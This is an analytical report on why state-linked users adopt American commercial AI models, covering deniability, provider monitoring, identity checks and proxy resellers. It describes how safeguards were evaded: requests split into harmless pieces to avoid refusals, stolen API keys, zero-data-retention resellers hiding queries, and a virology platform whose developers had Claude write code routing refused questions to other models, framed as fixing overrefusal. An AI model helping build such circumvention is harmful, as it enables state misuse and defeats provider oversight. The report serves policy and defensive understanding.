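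A state that uses a commercial model is not necessarily technically weak. A frontier model costs a great deal to train, requires staff who earn far more at companies than in government, and falls behind newer models within months. Even the Pentagon prefers buying models to building them, so it is not surprising that a consultant in Bamako would too.

The comparison is limited because American agencies buy from American companies. They can negotiate the terms and, for secret work, have the model installed on networks the government controls. A Chinese police officer with a ChatGPT account has none of these protections. A Chinese police force running Qwen on its own machines is closer to the Pentagon's arrangement.

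Official buyers can also find it harder to switch models than an officer with a private subscription, who can do it in an afternoon. In February 2026, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The order gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out, which suggests that the model was already part of systems that would take time to change.

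### What convenience predicts

The convenience explanation, unlike the capability-gap explanation, predicts that the work will be mostly routine, the models often cheap, and the users junior people or small contractors. It also predicts that users who lose access will move to the next easiest service instead of trying to regain it.

The prediction about routine work does best, because it covers the captions and spreadsheets that the capability gap struggled to explain.

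The evidence on cheap models is mixed. Three model lines account for nearly all of Anthropic's misuse cases. Haiku is the cheapest of them and Opus is not a budget model, but Anthropic doesn't say how the cases divide among the three.

Junior users and small outfits are also common, including students, a police academy user and a lone consultant. But they may seem common only because they are easier to catch, and a senior official who wants a briefing will usually have someone else type the request.

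Switching should be the best test of whether an office wants only convenience, because it is now technically easy. Moonshot's API accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so a programmer can often move a working system to Kimi by changing the address, key and model name, though the prompts may need some adjustment. An office that wanted only convenience would therefore have little reason to resist a ban.

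Some users leave, such as those Jacob Klein said had moved to open-source models, but others go to a lot of trouble to stay. Iranian propaganda workers relied on foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which are much less convenient than an account with a Chinese company that will accept them.

Those users must have wanted something besides convenience, perhaps a better model or a tool they already knew. Convenience also explains the use of American services less well in China, where local companies sell good hosted models and American companies refuse customers. It explains that use only if someone else has already found a way around the ban, such as an intermediary that sells access to Claude as easily as Moonshot sells access to Kimi.

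## Deniability, cover and the risk of being watched

Some state users may choose a commercial service because they expect it to hide who is behind the work. People often call this deniability, a term that covers three different things a state might want.

Deniability means that a state can plausibly disown an operation. A break-in at a ministry can be public knowledge, as long as nobody can show who was behind it. Cover means that the activity blends in with ordinary traffic or appears to be someone else's. Secrecy means that nobody sees the activity.

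A state can have secrecy without deniability, or the reverse. A police bureau that runs a model on its own machines has secrecy, but if its files leak, they will probably name the bureau. A propaganda campaign that posts thousands of comments has no secrecy, so it depends on deniability.

A commercial service may help with deniability and cover, but it harms secrecy because the provider receives every request.

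Using a commercial model also gives less cover than one might expect. When an agent such as Claude Code attacks a network, the commands reach the victim from computers the operator controls, so the victim sees no traffic to or from the model. The exception is malware that contacts a model from the infected computer, such as LAMEHUG, whose traffic to Hugging Face looked legitimate.

Users can also try to hide from the provider. Anthropic describes a lone hacktivist who ran a campaign for a month on stolen API keys and rotated them so that the requests mixed with those of the keys' real owners.

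Other users want to hide from readers that AI wrote their text. A scam network asked ChatGPT to remove the em dashes from its writing, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). The Russian operator who wrote for Radio Lengo Songo told Claude to drop formatting habits that would make the news sound like AI. Any decent model can follow such instructions, so the wish to hide AI authorship is no reason to choose an American one.

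### The argument for deniability

The argument is roughly that working through a commercial model lets a state disown its operations more convincingly, for three reasons. People all over the world use the same few models, so an attack run with one carries no national signature. Contractors and hired firms often do the work, so the state can say it gave no orders. Models also give everyone similar skills, so a sophisticated operation no longer points to a government.

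The conclusion also depends on the argument's weakest premise, that the state would not get the same benefits from a model it runs itself.

### Shared tools and national signatures

Investigators often identify hackers by their habits, such as which tools they use and in what order. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026) tested whether those habits persist when an AI model does the hacking. (An APT, or "advanced persistent threat", is a skilled hacking group that usually works for a state.) Agents running Claude Opus 4.6 received instructions based on public descriptions of five such groups, three Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean. The agents then attacked two simulated networks, one modelled on a company and one on a military organisation, while other AI agents defended the networks.

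All 20 attacks began with scanning, a search for network services and password guessing. In eight of the ten attacks on the company network, the agents took over the defenders' management software and used it to send commands, a technique that was not in any group's profile. Differences between the groups appeared only later in the attacks, and only on the company network, because the agents never got far into the military one.

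This is decent evidence for the premise about shared tools. Balassone and colleagues go further and argue that one country's hackers could now easily pass for another's. In the attacks on the company network, 55% to 80% of the techniques the agents used appeared in the official profile of the group they were imitating.

That match is limited evidence because real groups share many techniques, so a list that fits one group may fit several. The agents also did not send phishing emails, build their own malware, encrypt their communications with control servers or remove their traces. Those activities give investigators much of their evidence about real groups. The experiments used only one attacking model and mainly one agent program, so other combinations might behave differently.

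Real operators bring many more of their own tools. The Russian group GTG-20006 had two families of Windows malware, tools for attacking phones and its own phishing platform. Claude helped maintain these tools, but investigators could still recognise them.

The GTG-1002 case also shows that common tools don't prevent attribution. Anthropic's report gave no evidence for blaming a Chinese state group, but Jacob Klein gave some in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and the targets fit the goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence he could not reveal.

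Office hours are weak evidence for attribution, because any group can keep them on purpose. But the evidence about working hours came from Claude's usage logs, which Anthropic would not have had if the group had used its own model. In this case, using a commercial service made attribution easier.

### Contractors and hired firms

Anthropic says that hiring a private company to run an influence operation gives the client "plausible deniability", and one of its cases supports this. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used Claude to write for about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Many of the articles sided with the Congolese government in its conflict with Rwanda. Anthropic could not confirm who paid for them and found no evidence that any government directed the work, so if a government was behind it, using the agency hid its role from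 Anthropic.

Cover worked less well in an operation that promoted the interests of the United Arab Emirates. The operator ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. The operator also had Claude write speeches to be given as testimony to the UN Human Rights Council, and told it not to mention the UAE in them. An internal report called the network's apparent independence its "greatest strategic asset". But the operator's saved instructions for Claude named senior UAE officials as the recipients of the work, and Anthropic linked the operation to UAE government officials with high confidence.

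Contractors also use AI to write advertisements for their services. In GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025), OpenAI's Ben Nimmo describes one operation's apparent marketing material, which offered fake social media campaigns and help with recruiting intelligence sources. Another operation claimed that its software sent the Chinese security services real-time reports about protests in the West. It used ChatGPT to fix the code and write descriptions that could go into sales pitches. The AI provider can learn from such a pitch who the intended customer is, although the pitch may exaggerate.

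Hiring a contractor gives a state some deniability, as Anthropic's low and medium confidence in its two Chinese contractor cases suggests. The state gets this deniability whichever model the contractor uses, and governments hired such firms long before language models existed.

### Sophistication as a clue

Anthropic claims that an operation's sophistication no longer shows who is behind it, and this seems right, at least for hacking. The lone hacktivist with the stolen keys broke into at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations, including political parties and media outlets. An investigator who saw only the break-ins might reasonably have suspected an intelligence service.

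This makes it easier for a state to blame criminals or activists. But the benefit comes from the spread of AI in general, so a state hacking group that wrote all its code by hand could now blame a lone hacker with a chatbot just as plausibly.

Sophistication is also only one of several clues to who is behind an operation, and what users tell the model is a better one. The Iranian propaganda workers named their institutions, and one user in the operation against religious leaders told Claude that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. Anthropic can therefore attribute many cases with confidence even if it believes that sophistication is a poor clue.

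Victims don't have these conversations. If the provider publishes nothing and shares nothing, a state's denial may still hold up in public.

### What the provider can see

Providers can read many of their users' requests, keep them and share what they learn with governments. One Iranian user used Claude to compile handbooks for targeting American naval forces in the region, including a list of personnel taken from captions on public military photographs. The requests in effect revealed part of Iran's targeting work to Anthropic, an American company, which passed intelligence about the case to government authorities.

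The user had also used the same account to help design software for mass surveillance inside Iran and to analyse the members of a private Telegram group. The user might have wanted to keep these jobs separate, but investigators who found any one of them could find the others.

The Takaichi case revealed even more. Lyngaas reports in *A Chinese official's use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation* that the user treated ChatGPT like a diary. One entry described operators who posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident in the United States that their public statements had broken the law. In Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026), Nimmo says the operation "revealed a lot about China's strategy". The teams ran DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines, but that couldn't protect them once one person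 pasted the results into ChatGPT.

Avoiding American companies does not guarantee secrecy. DeepSeek passed Claude some requests from an IT worker handling data from an agency linked to Russia's Ministry of Defence, including working passwords or keys for a government database. Google Cloud describes underground services, such as Xanthorox, that claim to run their own models but rely partly on commercial ones.

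Providers agree not to keep the text of some business customers. A reseller that served virologists at military institutions used a service covered by such an agreement to hide its customers' questions. But its developers also used Claude through ordinary accounts, which apparently helped Anthropic find the platform.

Providers' logs may become more useful for tracing attacks. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) studies how to link an agent's behaviour to the account that runs it. One method uses "canaries", distinctive pieces of text that an agent picks up during an interaction. The agent sends the text it reads to the model, so the provider can search its logs for the canary and find the account.

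Chocron and colleagues report that exact matching works when the operator isn't trying to avoid it, and that their full method also works when operators alter the text. But finding an account may not identify the person using it, since the account may be stolen or registered under a false name.

### Why users accept the risk

Some users probably don't think about the provider at all. In the OpenAI case involving the Chinese company with provincial clients, the operators asked ChatGPT to polish a report on how to keep Facebook from noticing their fake accounts. They had studied Facebook's detection systems closely and planned backup accounts in case of bans, yet they gave the plan to another American company that looks for covert campaigns. Perhaps they thought of ChatGPT only as a writing tool and didn't consider that they could be caught there too.

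Not every user can have been unaware of the risk of being watched. The virologists' reseller tried to hide its customers' requests, and many users connected through VPNs. These steps could hide where a user was, but the provider still received the content of the requests and could keep it unless it had agreed not to. Some users may have used a VPN only because the service would not work without one.

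The penalty for being caught is usually small, at least for the individual user. Providers can close accounts, but they can't arrest a police officer in China or Iran. They often don't publish the user's name either, so the user's superiors may never learn who was careless. Suppose an office has a one-in-five chance each month of losing its account and needs eight hours of work to replace it. It would lose an average of 0.2 × 8, or 1.6 hours of work a month, which a useful model could save in a morning.

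The harm to the state can be far greater, but the person who chooses the service doesn't bear it, as with contractors who paste in government documents.

Some users may also believe that splitting the work into harmless pieces protects them. This can avoid a refusal, as it did for the GTG-1002 operators, but Klein told VentureBeat that the attack became visible when investigators looked at the requests together. OpenAI also says it looks for patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges. Splitting therefore delays detection, but the pieces remain in the provider's logs, where someone can put them back together.

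Short-lived accounts have a similar weakness. One Iranian malware developer spread the work over free accounts in 16 one-person organisations, and Anthropic still connected them. It also found that two of the three Chinese "stability maintenance" operations used the same VPN exit point. But nobody can count the users whose accounts Anthropic failed to connect, so short-lived accounts may work better than the published cases suggest.

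Some users also spread a job over several companies' models. Nimmo told Axios that this leaves investigators with "just a glimpse" of how they use any one model. The users may intend this, or they may be choosing the best model for each part of the job. Providers can share their findings, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the Kenyan case.

### Operators who want to be seen

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, drew a different conclusion from GTG-1002. She told CyberScoop that a Chinese state hacker who wanted to stay hidden would probably have built something in-house, because companies like Anthropic are good at detecting misuse. "So they did want to be seen," she said. She suggested that the attack may have been a message to Washington that Chinese hackers could now do what people there feared.

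There is very little evidence for this idea. Saade inferred the motive from the choice of Claude, but the capability gap and convenience can also explain that choice. Her argument assumes that the group had a private model good enough for the job, which nobody has shown. No public statement, leaked order or claim of responsibility supports the idea.

It would also have been an unreliable way to send a message. The operators couldn't know whether Anthropic would detect them, blame China or publish anything. A state that wanted to demonstrate its abilities could have left a clear sign on a victim's network.

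A desire to be seen explains other cases even less well. Neither a police academy student's list of people to monitor nor a procurement manager's spreadsheet is a message to Washington. That desire might explain a few hacking operations at most.

### Noisy agents

In CyberScoop's *Google finds state-sponsored hackers use AI at 'all stages' of attack cycle* (February 2026), Google's John Hultquist argued that some espionage groups may not want the speed and scale of AI agents if using them makes operations easier to detect. On average, he expected agents to help small criminal groups more than state hackers. Criminals who steal data for ransom soon announce themselves anyway, so they lose less by being easy to detect.

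The simulated attacks partly support Hultquist. Defenders most often noticed the agents because of their scanning and password guessing, according to Balassone and colleagues. In the fastest case, defenders detected the attacker in about eight minutes, but it still took over every computer on the network. The agents also had no special instructions or tools for staying hidden, and a careful intelligence service would presumably supply both.

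GTG-20006 is the best counterexample because it seems to be the kind of espionage group that should avoid agents, yet it used them widely while working hard to stay hidden from its victims. It rebuilt malware that had been detected and copied WhatsApp conversations in a way meant to keep their owners from noticing. Agents can do much of this work outside the victim's network, where their speed won't alert the victim.

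A group that hides well from its victims can still be easy to spot for the company that runs its model. GTG-1002's requests came faster than any person could have typed them, and Klein told VentureBeat that it was "like watching a machine pretending to be human".

Hultquist's later view that all attackers now use AI in some capacity is compatible with his earlier point, because a cautious group might use a model to translate documents or study software but have people carry out the break-in.

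### Motive or by-product

Deniability looks much more like a by-product of choosing American models than a motive for it. A state can get most of the same deniability by hiring a contractor or using any popular model, including one it runs itself. An account with an American provider adds little and creates a record that can expose the state's role. Users who chose the service mainly to hide that role would be unlikely to explain it to the model.

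Cover is a more plausible motive in a few cases, such as APT28's use of Hugging Face for LAMEHUG. But LAMEHUG used a Chinese model on an American host, so the case doesn't explain why anyone would choose Claude or ChatGPT.

The published cases can't rule out deniability as a motive, because they mostly leave out careful users. An intelligence service that used American models for deniability would keep names out of its prompts, pay through people with no link to the state and perhaps leave false clues, such as writing in another country's language or keeping its working hours. If it did this well, a provider might classify it as an ordinary criminal or never notice it.

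Deniability or cover would be a likely motive if a group paid extra and took risks to use an American model for its most sensitive work, despite having its own model that was as good and as easy to use. If it moved that work to its own model as soon as the model was good enough, it probably wanted capability or convenience. The best evidence would come from inside the state, such as an order or contract requiring staff to use a foreign service because it would be harder to trace. The police reports that OpenAI saw suggest the opposite preference, since they emphasise Chinese models on local machines.

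## Identity checks, regional bans and the resale market

State users who want an American model need access to an account. If the provider knew who they were, it could turn them away. Banks have dealt for decades with customers who hide their identity, and AI companies have begun to copy the banks' "know your customer" (KYC) checks.

A KYC check tells a provider who holds an account. In many of the state cases, somebody else was using it.

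### Know your customer

Governments introduced know-your-customer (KYC) rules to fight financial crimes such as money laundering and terrorist financing, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). A bank that follows them identifies the customer, finds the real owner, monitors the account and reports suspicious activity. American banks must have procedures for forming a reasonable belief that they know each customer's true identity, as *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes.

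Banks look for the real owner of a company because almost anyone can register one. For most corporate customers, an American bank has to identify each person who owns at least a quarter of the company, and someone who runs it. It then looks for payments that don't fit the customer's business. If a bakery starts receiving large transfers from arms dealers, the bank must report this to the Treasury without telling the bakery.

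Other industries check their customers less thoroughly. Companies that export AI chips, for example, mostly just collect information, such as addresses and financial statements, to make sure that a buyer isn't a front. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that exporters also screen customers against government lists, verify who really owns them and confirm in writing that any warning signs have been resolved.

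### From location to identity

AI companies started by checking where a request came from, which is much simpler than verifying who sent it. A regional ban blocks a Canadian tourist in Shanghai but allows a Chinese intelligence officer in Toronto. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks should classify both correctly, but they require the provider to collect far more information.

OpenAI never officially offered its API in China, but many developers there could use it for a long time. In June 2024, OpenAI warned them that it would start blocking traffic from unsupported countries on 9 July. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, said its service for eligible customers in China would not change, so some Chinese companies could still buy the same models from Microsoft. More than a year later, RTÉ reported that some people in China were using VPNs to reach ChatGPT and Claude.

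A ban based on location also misses Chinese companies with offices abroad. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) extended the company's written rules to bar any organisation, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places Anthropic doesn't serve. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to train competing models.

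TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) calls the ban the first public move by a major American AI company to block customers because of who owns them, and reports that it could affect hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Accepting that risk makes the policy harder to dismiss as public relations.

Ownership is difficult to establish, though. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a firm in Singapore, which owns 60% of a firm in Ireland. The Chinese company's share of the Irish firm's profits is only 36%, but it can control the Irish firm through the Singaporean one. Anthropic's policy seems to cover this case because it also refers to ownership structures that give a banned country control. But Anthropic can apply the rule only if it knows about the chain, and the Irish firm has no reason to mention it.

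In April 2025, OpenAI introduced an identity check for developers who wanted its most advanced models. To gain "Verified Organization" status, they needed a government ID from a supported country (Singh (2025), in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*). The stated aim was to reduce unsafe use. Outlook Business' *OpenAI to Require ID Verification for Businesses to Access Future AI Models* lists preventing intellectual property theft as another aim. OpenAI had earlier investigated a group linked to DeepSeek for extracting data. In April 2026, TechRadar reported that Anthropic would require Claude users to provide a passport or driving licence for certain capabilities.

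According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual verifying their identity shows a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone who verifies on behalf of an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic can require the check when a user tries certain features, during routine reviews or for other safety reasons. It has not disclosed what share of users will be asked to verify, according to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*.

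OpenAI's checks on businesses go somewhat further. *API Organization Verification* says the company may check a business's details against official registration or tax records and screen the business for risk. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder for one person to open hundreds.

Anthropic bans accounts that fail an identity check prompted by signs of abuse, while OpenAI lets users who are not approved keep the access they already have. OpenAI's policy makes sense for honest customers with a blurry passport photo, but it also means that a police officer who only wants help with status reports can ignore the identity check.

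| KYC step | American banks | Anthropic and OpenAI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Required for every account | Only for some features and accounts |
| Find the real owner | Required for most companies | Anthropic has an ownership rule, but its standard form asks only for a name, address and registration number |
| Watch behaviour | Required | Both do this, though some contracts limit what they keep |
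| Report suspicion | Required | Voluntary |

AI companies are better placed than banks to monitor behaviour. A bank sees names and amounts and has to guess what a payment is for, while an AI company can often read the request. Anthropic and OpenAI found most of their published cases by monitoring behaviour, usually without knowing the user's legal name.

### What the law requires

As of early December 2026, no American law requires AI companies to verify who their customers are. Sanctions law comes closest, because it forbids American companies to serve certain people, organisations and countries. This gives AI companies a reason to screen customers but doesn't require them to check identity documents. The EU's AI Act doesn't require identity checks either.

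Since 2023, China has required companies that offer synthetic text, image or video generation there to tie users to a real identity, for example through a phone or ID number. The Chinese government can therefore probably identify an official who uses a local chatbot more easily than one who uses an American chatbot through a reseller. This might matter to an employee who is breaking office rules, though no published case shows that it has influenced anyone's choice of chatbot.

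*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a voluntary promise in one company's safety framework, apparently NVIDIA's, to apply know-your-customer (KYC) screening to customers who need a high volume of output. Screening based on volume might catch a hacking group that runs agents all day, but it would miss an office that writes a few briefings on dissidents.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department went much further than KYC by ordering Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign staff, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department later exempted some trusted partners from the order for Mythos 5,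 then withdrew the order on 30 June (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

The order shows how little a provider may know about its users. To comply without a shutdown, Anthropic would have needed the nationality of every user, including every employee of every business customer, which is more information than even a bank collects.

The order's legal basis was also uncertain. For years, the Commerce Department had advised companies that using software over the internet, without receiving the software itself, was not an export. Mayer Brown points out that Congress was still considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access, and that this suggests the department didn't already have that power. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. S&P Global (2026) reports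 that the head of the department's export control bureau told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and didn't need to.

The GUARD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 3062*, 2025), which reached the full Senate in May 2026, would make chatbot companies verify users' ages, but an age check wouldn't show whether a user works for the Chinese police. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). Unlike banks, they wouldn't be required to report it.

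A rule that took effect in November covers advanced chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it also removed the Biden administration's export category for model weights. Identity checks therefore remain mostly a matter of company policy, and AI companies can drop them at any time.

### The resale market

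A proxy reseller sells access to models through accounts it controls. It forwards each customer's request to the AI company and returns the answer. The AI company sees an account that may have a valid name, payment card and location, but none of these are the customer's.

OpenAI's terms forbid customers from renting out accounts or selling API keys, the codes that let software use an account, while Anthropic's terms allow resale only with its approval (*KeyPooling*, 2026). Customers can still build their own products on these models. An app that helps students write essays is allowed, for example, even though it sends other people's requests through one account, as a reseller does. The AI company has to tell such apps apart from unauthorised resellers, often from traffic alone.

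Nobody knows the size of the resale market, but academic research contains evidence of its customers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched the published code of papers from two large AI conferences. Of 92 projects that used commercial models through an API, 21 used at least one unofficial reseller. A wider search found 17 resellers in 187 papers, most of them by researchers in places such as China where access is restricted. These customers were all researchers who published their code, so the true number must be far larger.

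The sellers are hard to hold responsible. Zhang and colleagues could not clearly identify the operators of 15 of the 17 services, and only one had a valid company registration in China. Four had closed by the time the paper appeared. Eleven ran on the same family of free software for managing accounts, so a new seller doesn't have to build much.

Some of these resellers probably don't deliver the model they advertise. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model offerings, and 11 failed a test designed to recognise a model by its answers. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. *KBF* (2026) found a mismatch in 7 of 28 resold models, mostly in expensive versions of Claude.

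A low price seems to be a warning sign that a reseller is not delivering the official model. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Answers differed measurably from the official model's at seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price, and at two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few resellers, a difference this large could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but it makes commercial sense, because a reseller that undercuts the official price has to get its access for less, serve a cheaper model or lose money.

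Low prices can also be misleading. For identical requests, five of the 20 resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did. Wu and colleagues could check the bills at six resellers, one of which charged for the extra tokens.

None of these studies focused on state users. Wu and colleagues tested only services with an English interface that accepted credit cards or PayPal, which leaves out many that a Chinese police bureau might use. A mismatch doesn't prove that a reseller swapped the model, since added instructions or different settings can also change the answers.

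Still, the results matter for the capability gap, because a state user who buys "Claude" from a cheap reseller may be getting a weaker model, perhaps one the user could have run without help. An office that only needs captions may never notice, but a user who searches for software flaws probably would, and would have a reason to pay more for a reliable seller.

Resale also makes secrecy harder to keep, because the reseller can read and store everything that passes through it. According to Anthropic, operators of proxy services often save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI labs as training data. A careful intelligence service might worry more about the reseller than about Anthropic, because it may not know who the reseller is.

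State-linked hackers use the same kinds of tools. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described one China-linked group that tried to automate opening premium accounts. Another, which targets governments in South and Southeast Asia, pooled accounts from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Pooling spreads the cost among several users and lets work continue when one account is lost. It also mixes different people's requests, so each person's habits are harder to recognise.

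### Other people's accounts

A stolen API key bypasses identity checks because its real owner has already passed them. The thief can send requests until someone notices. Criminals used one victim's key for three weeks, and a hacktivist rotated between stolen keys.

AI keys can leak in large numbers. In March 2026, criminals tampered with several widely used pieces of software, including one that connects programs to AI models. Google Threat Intelligence Group warned that this could expose many companies' AI keys. A know-your-customer rule can't do much about stolen keys. Spending limits and alerts for unusual use would help more, since they reduce what a stolen key is worth.

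Banks check who owns a corporate customer in order to detect shell companies. Anthropic reports that the Chinese lab MiniMax runs a proxy service through a company with no obvious connection to the lab. The service sells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and none of MiniMax's own. Anthropic thinks its purpose is to collect the models' answers for training. A shell company like this might well pass a check that covered only its name and registration number.

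Cloud marketplaces let customers legally buy access to a model without dealing directly with the AI company that made it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell other companies' models to their own cloud customers, and the cloud company signs the contract and takes the payment. An AI company's ban then works only as well as the cloud company's checks, as Microsoft's Chinese customers showed in 2024.

Hospitals, banks and law firms have good reasons to want a zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreement, under which the AI company keeps no text of their requests or the model's answers. Filters can still block a request as it comes in, but investigators can't read it later. If a reseller gets such an agreement, or buys from someone who has one, the AI company doesn't know who is sending the requests and can't look up what they asked before.

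### The virologists' platform

In May 2026, a user asked for help with a grant application, and one of Anthropic's filters blocked every message about it. The proposed research could have made a virus more dangerous, though Anthropic acknowledges that similar work can lead to vaccines. The application described civilian researchers, but the work was planned for a military research institute. Despite the blocks, Anthropic investigated because of the combination of topic and institution.

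Investigators found that such requests normally went through a platform that served dozens of life scientists. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The platform made its traffic appear to come from the United States and used a ZDR service, so Anthropic had no stored record of what the platform's customers asked. Anthropic doesn't name the countries or institutions, and it doesn't claim the scientists meant harm.

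The developers also used Claude to build the platform, outside the ZDR service, through resellers and accounts in invented names. In those conversations, they described academic researchers as customers who were bothered by Claude's refusals. To satisfy them, the developers had built a system that sent sensitive questions to a competitor's model when Claude wouldn't answer.

Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that hid the platform's location, and told governments and the other affected AI companies. The operator was back within days. A few weeks later, its developers were working from ordinary subscriptions under new names, and its customers were still reaching Claude through companies with zero-data-retention agreements.

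After the ban, the platform's developers made it send biology questions straight to more permissive models, and they added a test that failed if Claude received a question it would normally refuse. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers presented the task as a fix for excessive refusals. The virus research continued, and Claude helped edit the resulting documents.

The filter worked without identifying the user, and the developers eventually chose to avoid it. The ban targeted the people themselves and delayed them by a few days. The scientists still had help after the developers avoided Claude's filter, because the questions went to another model. Anthropic doesn't say how good that model's answers were.

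The same report describes two other cases. In one, a researcher in an unsupported country got past the regional ban and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about a dangerous virus. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models kept this work on its weakest ones, and Anthropic thinks the help they gave was mostly clerical. In the other, a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers sent tens of thousands of messages in a few days. One customer used Opus 5 to write an entire grant application for a state-linked laboratory in about an hour. The filters allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

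Most of the roughly 35 research projects in Anthropic's 30-day review were ordinary civilian science. The regional ban had evidently failed to keep out the scientists running them. If it had worked perfectly, it would have stopped a few worrying projects and a larger number of harmless ones.

### How long a ban lasts

The effect of repeated bans depends on how long an account survives and how long it takes to replace. If an account lasts L days on average and a new one takes R days to get, the user has access for this share of the time:

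*access = L ÷ (L + R)*

Suppose an account lasts 60 days and takes three days to replace. The user then has access 95% of the time. If stricter identity checks raised the replacement time to 20 days, access would fall to 75%. If replacement still took three days but the provider found the account after ten days instead of 60, access would fall to 77%.

These numbers are invented, but the formula suggests that quick detection can do as much as strict checks at sign-up. Resellers keep spare accounts because, if a replacement is ready when an account closes, R is close to zero and the user hardly notices the ban. One proxy network that served the Chinese lab Moonshot had 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of them apparently in Singapore or Japan.

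Identity checks could make such a network much more expensive. If every account required a physical ID and a live selfie from a different person, the operator would have to find 5,380 people or forge documents for that many. At present, most accounts may never face a check, so the operator can lose the ones that do and keep using the rest.

### Objections

Privacy advocates object that identity checks create a valuable collection of passport and face images. ID Tech Wire cites a warning from the US Government Accountability Office about the concentration of identity data among vendors. In October 2025, for example, the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained about 70,000 users' ID photos through a contractor.

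Anthropic replies that it doesn't use the data for training, and that the images stay with its contractor, Persona, unless Anthropic needs to look at them, such as during an appeal. This keeps the passports separate from the chat logs, but it doesn't stop identity data from concentrating at one contractor, since OpenAI's users have also had to go through Persona. The best protection is probably to check fewer people, which is roughly what the companies do now. Exiled dissidents have particular reason to worry, because a leak could connect their names to the questions they asked.

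Checks also shut out people who have done nothing wrong. *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a long-standing customer who passed the ID scan but got neither access nor an explanation. OpenAI confirms that staff can't override a result or give more details about a decision. Customers who are refused have few alternatives because few companies sell frontier models, whereas someone refused by a bank can usually try another.

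Regional bans exclude far more people than failed ID scans do. Researchers in China submit a large share of papers to major AI conferences, and some need American models to compare with their own. Zhang and colleagues argue that using a reseller is not in itself misconduct. The harm comes when a paper reports results for a model that the reseller may never have provided. An exception for vetted universities could help, but Anthropic objects to Chinese companies because the state can force them to cooperate, and the same objection applies to Chinese universities.

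A more practical objection is that people can pass identity checks with forged or borrowed identities. Banks have asked for documents for decades, and criminals still open accounts with fake papers or pay others to open them. Even so, every extra identity costs money and involves another person who might make a mistake or talk. With a limit of one account per person, this cost grows with the size of the network, so the limit should hurt large resellers more than a small office that needs only one or two accounts.

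The cost to honest companies seems manageable. TensorFeed, a site for developers, estimates that each ID check costs $0.50 to $2.00 and that setting up the system takes two to four weeks of engineering. If this rough estimate from a single source is about right, a small company with 10,000 customers would pay $5,000 to $20,000 to check them all once. Losing customers who don't want to show a passport could easily cost more, particularly if a competitor doesn't ask for one. A legal requirement would put American companies on an equal footing with each other, but not with a Chinese company that welcomes Chinese customers.

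### Whom the checks stop

Identity checks work best against people who won't put much effort into evading them. The Moscow procurement manager who used Claude to merge spreadsheets would probably have given up if Anthropic had demanded a passport from a supported country. Many of the police officers and editors who wanted help with routine writing might have given up too. They would have lost little, because other models can do the same work.

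Business checks could also catch some false stories. The Chinese user who designed an anti-torpedo weapon claimed to be a manufacturer in the American defence sector. A real American manufacturer could supply a registration number and a contact reachable by phone. But the check would help only if Anthropic compared the claim in the conversation with the identity behind the account.

Organised groups with a reseller lose days or weeks, as the virologists' platform did. To control their access, the provider has to identify the reseller's customers, or at least make the reseller responsible for identifying them. The vetting that Anthropic wants for advanced biology help would require evidence about the user's institution and some stored data. This would end anonymous use through a ZDR reseller, at least for the work that worries Anthropic most.

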